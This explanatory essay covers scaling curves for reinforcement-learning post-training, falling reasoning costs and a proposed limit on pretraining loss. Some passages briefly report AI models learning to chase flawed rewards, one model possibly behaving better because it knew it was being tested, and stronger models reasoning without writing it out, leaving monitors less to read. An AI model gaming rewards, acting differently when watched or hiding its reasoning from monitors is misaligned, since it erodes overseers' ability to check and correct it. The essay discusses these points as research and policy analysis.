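If post-training is to be an input to a forecast, someone has to forecast it too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did so for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They measured the average share of correct attempts, *R*, on 1,000 problems that they kept out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

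*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub> ÷ *C*)<sup>*B*</sup>),

where *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Researchers closely predicted the score of a model with 8 billion weights at 100,000 GPU-hours from the first 50,000 hours of the run. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they predicted the score at 45,000 hours from the first 16,000. These forecasts covered a factor of two or three, while Meta's forecast for Llama 3 covered a factor of almost 4,000 in pretraining compute.

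*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that predictions in mathematics are highly reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, but predictions in coding and planning are less reliable. It also finds that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as an S-shaped curve, because most training runs stop long before the curve flattens. The two invented curves below, which both start at 20% but have ceilings of 50% and 80%, show why this matters.

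| Compute | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26.0% | 27.0% |
| 0.5 | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 60.7% |
| 100 | 49.7% | 72.7% |

Someone who stopped at a compute of 1 could predict the score at 2 to within a point without knowing which curve the model was on. At 16, choosing the wrong curve would put the prediction off by 12 points. Long-range forecasts depend most on the ceiling, which is the hardest part of the curve to estimate from short runs.

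Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to one combination of model, training problems and method. Khatri and colleagues raised theirs from 0.52 to 0.61 just by calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. That change taught the model no mathematics, so the method, not the base model, had set the limit at 0.52. They also found that some methods that do better than others in small runs do worse in large ones. Because *R* is an average over attempts, a model could also reach a higher ceiling just by more often producing solutions it can already find, so we can't tell from the curve whether reinforcement learning adds abilities.

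### The cost of more training and longer reasoning

Laboratories have been increasing reinforcement learning compute much faster than they can sustain. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without example solutions. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI's grew by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

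Tenfold increases are cheap only at first. The next table starts from R1-Zero's share and keeps pretraining fixed at 1 unit.

| Reinforcement learning | Total compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 1.04 | |
| 0.375 | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
| 3.75 | 4.75 | 3.5 times |
| 37.5 | 38.5 | 8.1 times |

If each tenfold increase in post-training compute adds about the same number of points, as the straight-line fit implies, the early gains take very little compute, while the later ones require a laboratory to multiply its total compute. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 probably came from these early gains. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training now takes 55% of the leading laboratories' compute, which suggests that they have already made most of them.

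The compute needed for longer reasoning follows a similar curve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy rising in a straight line only because each step along the horizontal axis multiplied the compute, so steady gains in accuracy needed exponentially more of it. Sampling many answers and keeping a correct one gives much the same line, so the line alone isn't evidence of better reasoning, though a steeper slope or a higher plateau would be.

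Forethought worried about o3's result on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. o3 scored 88%, compared with 32% for o1. But at its highest setting, o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as o1 did at its lowest, and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. Forethought assumed that costs would fall fourfold a year, threefold from better algorithms and the rest from cheaper hardware. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes five years, since 4<sup>5</sup> is 1,024.

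Costs fell much faster. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored about 90% on its benchmark for roughly $12 a puzzle, about 250 times less than a year earlier. Developers had been working on that benchmark, so costs elsewhere may have fallen less. Still, this suggests that later models can do cheaply what earlier models could do only with long, expensive reasoning, and that a forecaster who uses general trends to predict when the price will fall can be wrong by years.

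### Will elicitation run out?

People who accept that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities can still make very different forecasts. They may expect elicitation to be a one-time gain, because a base model has a limited stock of latent ability, and once post-training has drawn it out, further progress requires a better base model. Or they may expect the same reinforcement learning to add more ability with each better base model.

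A laboratory could test whether newer post-training adds more to a newer base model by applying an old and a new post-training method to both an old and a new base model. These scores are invented.

| | Old post-training | New post-training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| New base model, if the return is constant | 120 | 130 | 10 |
| New base model, if the return rises | 120 | 140 | 20 |

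We can almost never get all four scores from released models, because companies change pretraining and post-training at the same time. To test for a one-time gain, the laboratory would instead keep one base model and improve its post-training for several years. If the gain is one-time, further improvements should shrink towards zero whatever method the laboratory tries. Both expectations could be right, since a better base model might have more abilities for post-training to draw out, but still a limited number.

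Some evidence suggests that the return on post-training rises as pretraining improves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that Llama 4 Scout matched and then passed the 8-billion-weight model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues found that Scout had a higher ceiling. But Scout may have started ahead, in which case it would need less training to reach the same score even if the return were constant. Davidson and colleagues observe that step-by-step prompting typically helps larger models more, and that many such methods work only above a certain size.

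OpenAI's loss curve is evidence against the idea that better base models also make reinforcement learning more productive. If they did, the faster fall in loss in 2026 should have made the capability indices rise much faster, but METR found no such change. Either reinforcement learning didn't become more productive, or something else slowed down at the same time.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) is the best attempt to measure progress at a fixed loss. Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured their base models' loss on text newer than any of them, and fitted the Epoch Capabilities Index as a linear function of that loss and the release date. At the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about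 half of their progress didn't depend on lower loss. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code, which makes the use of code for OpenAI's curve a little less worrying.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that elicitation had already run out by 2025. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because a linear fit assumes the same gain every year and would average out a slowdown. The fit also doesn't allow post-training to help more at a lower loss, so it can't detect whether it does. Open models often learn from the outputs of stronger closed ones, so some of the 6.9 points may come from the better base models behind those closed ones.

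### Limits on pretraining loss

How much models can still improve at a fixed loss has become a policy question. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal for common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would commit not to train past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of what would meet this condition is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

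Loss is attractive because one number covers a wide range of abilities, including some that nobody thinks to test for. It doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also has an advantage over the compute thresholds in current law, which can miss capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, which most of 2026's Claude models did not reach. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run.

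Kaplan also wants to pace development, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which 机器之心 describes in detail. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's text would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Another is that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. They might change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train partly on a different objective. By contrast, to make a model look worse on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

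His remaining objection is that a limit would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Its automated audits measure misaligned behaviour, and lower scores are better. Four recent models, ordered from the smallest base model to the largest, scored as follows.

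| Model | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The trend fits Kaplan's argument, but Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan also grants that stronger base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which would leave monitors with less to read, though he expects monitors to improve along with the models. Results from four models at one company are weak evidence against that risk.

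*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of how loss can be manipulated. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would spot that at once but might miss a milder version. Suppose one token in 1,000 is of a kind to which a model would normally give a probability of 0.5, and its developer trains it to give one in a million instead. Average loss rises by (13.8 − 0.7) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.013, which is nearly half the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger internal model. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model to bring out whatever its developer has hidden.

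Even honest companies would need a common scale. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit because they split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Measuring bits per byte on a shared dataset would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put one together fairly easily.

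A limit on loss might not slow progress much, even if companies fully complied. If Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading closed models, which he doubts, the limit would at most halve the pace, from about 27 index points over two years to about 14. Companies that couldn't improve their base models would also put more people and computing into post-training, so progress from post-training might speed up, unless there were no more abilities left to draw out.

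Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. That system could then most likely build smarter AI despite the limit. This is their judgement, and nobody has measured how much ability post-training could still draw out of current base models. If they are right, the limit comes too late to serve its purpose. If elicitation is a one-time gain that has nearly run out, the limit would be very effective.

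They also worry that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit was in force, and that a company could catch up very quickly by using them all at once when it ended. OpenAI's sudden fall in loss in 2026 may have been an example, if it did come from two years of unused improvements. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit in its current form as a first standard to amend, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

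Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies and test models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait some days before using a newly trained model for their own research. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.
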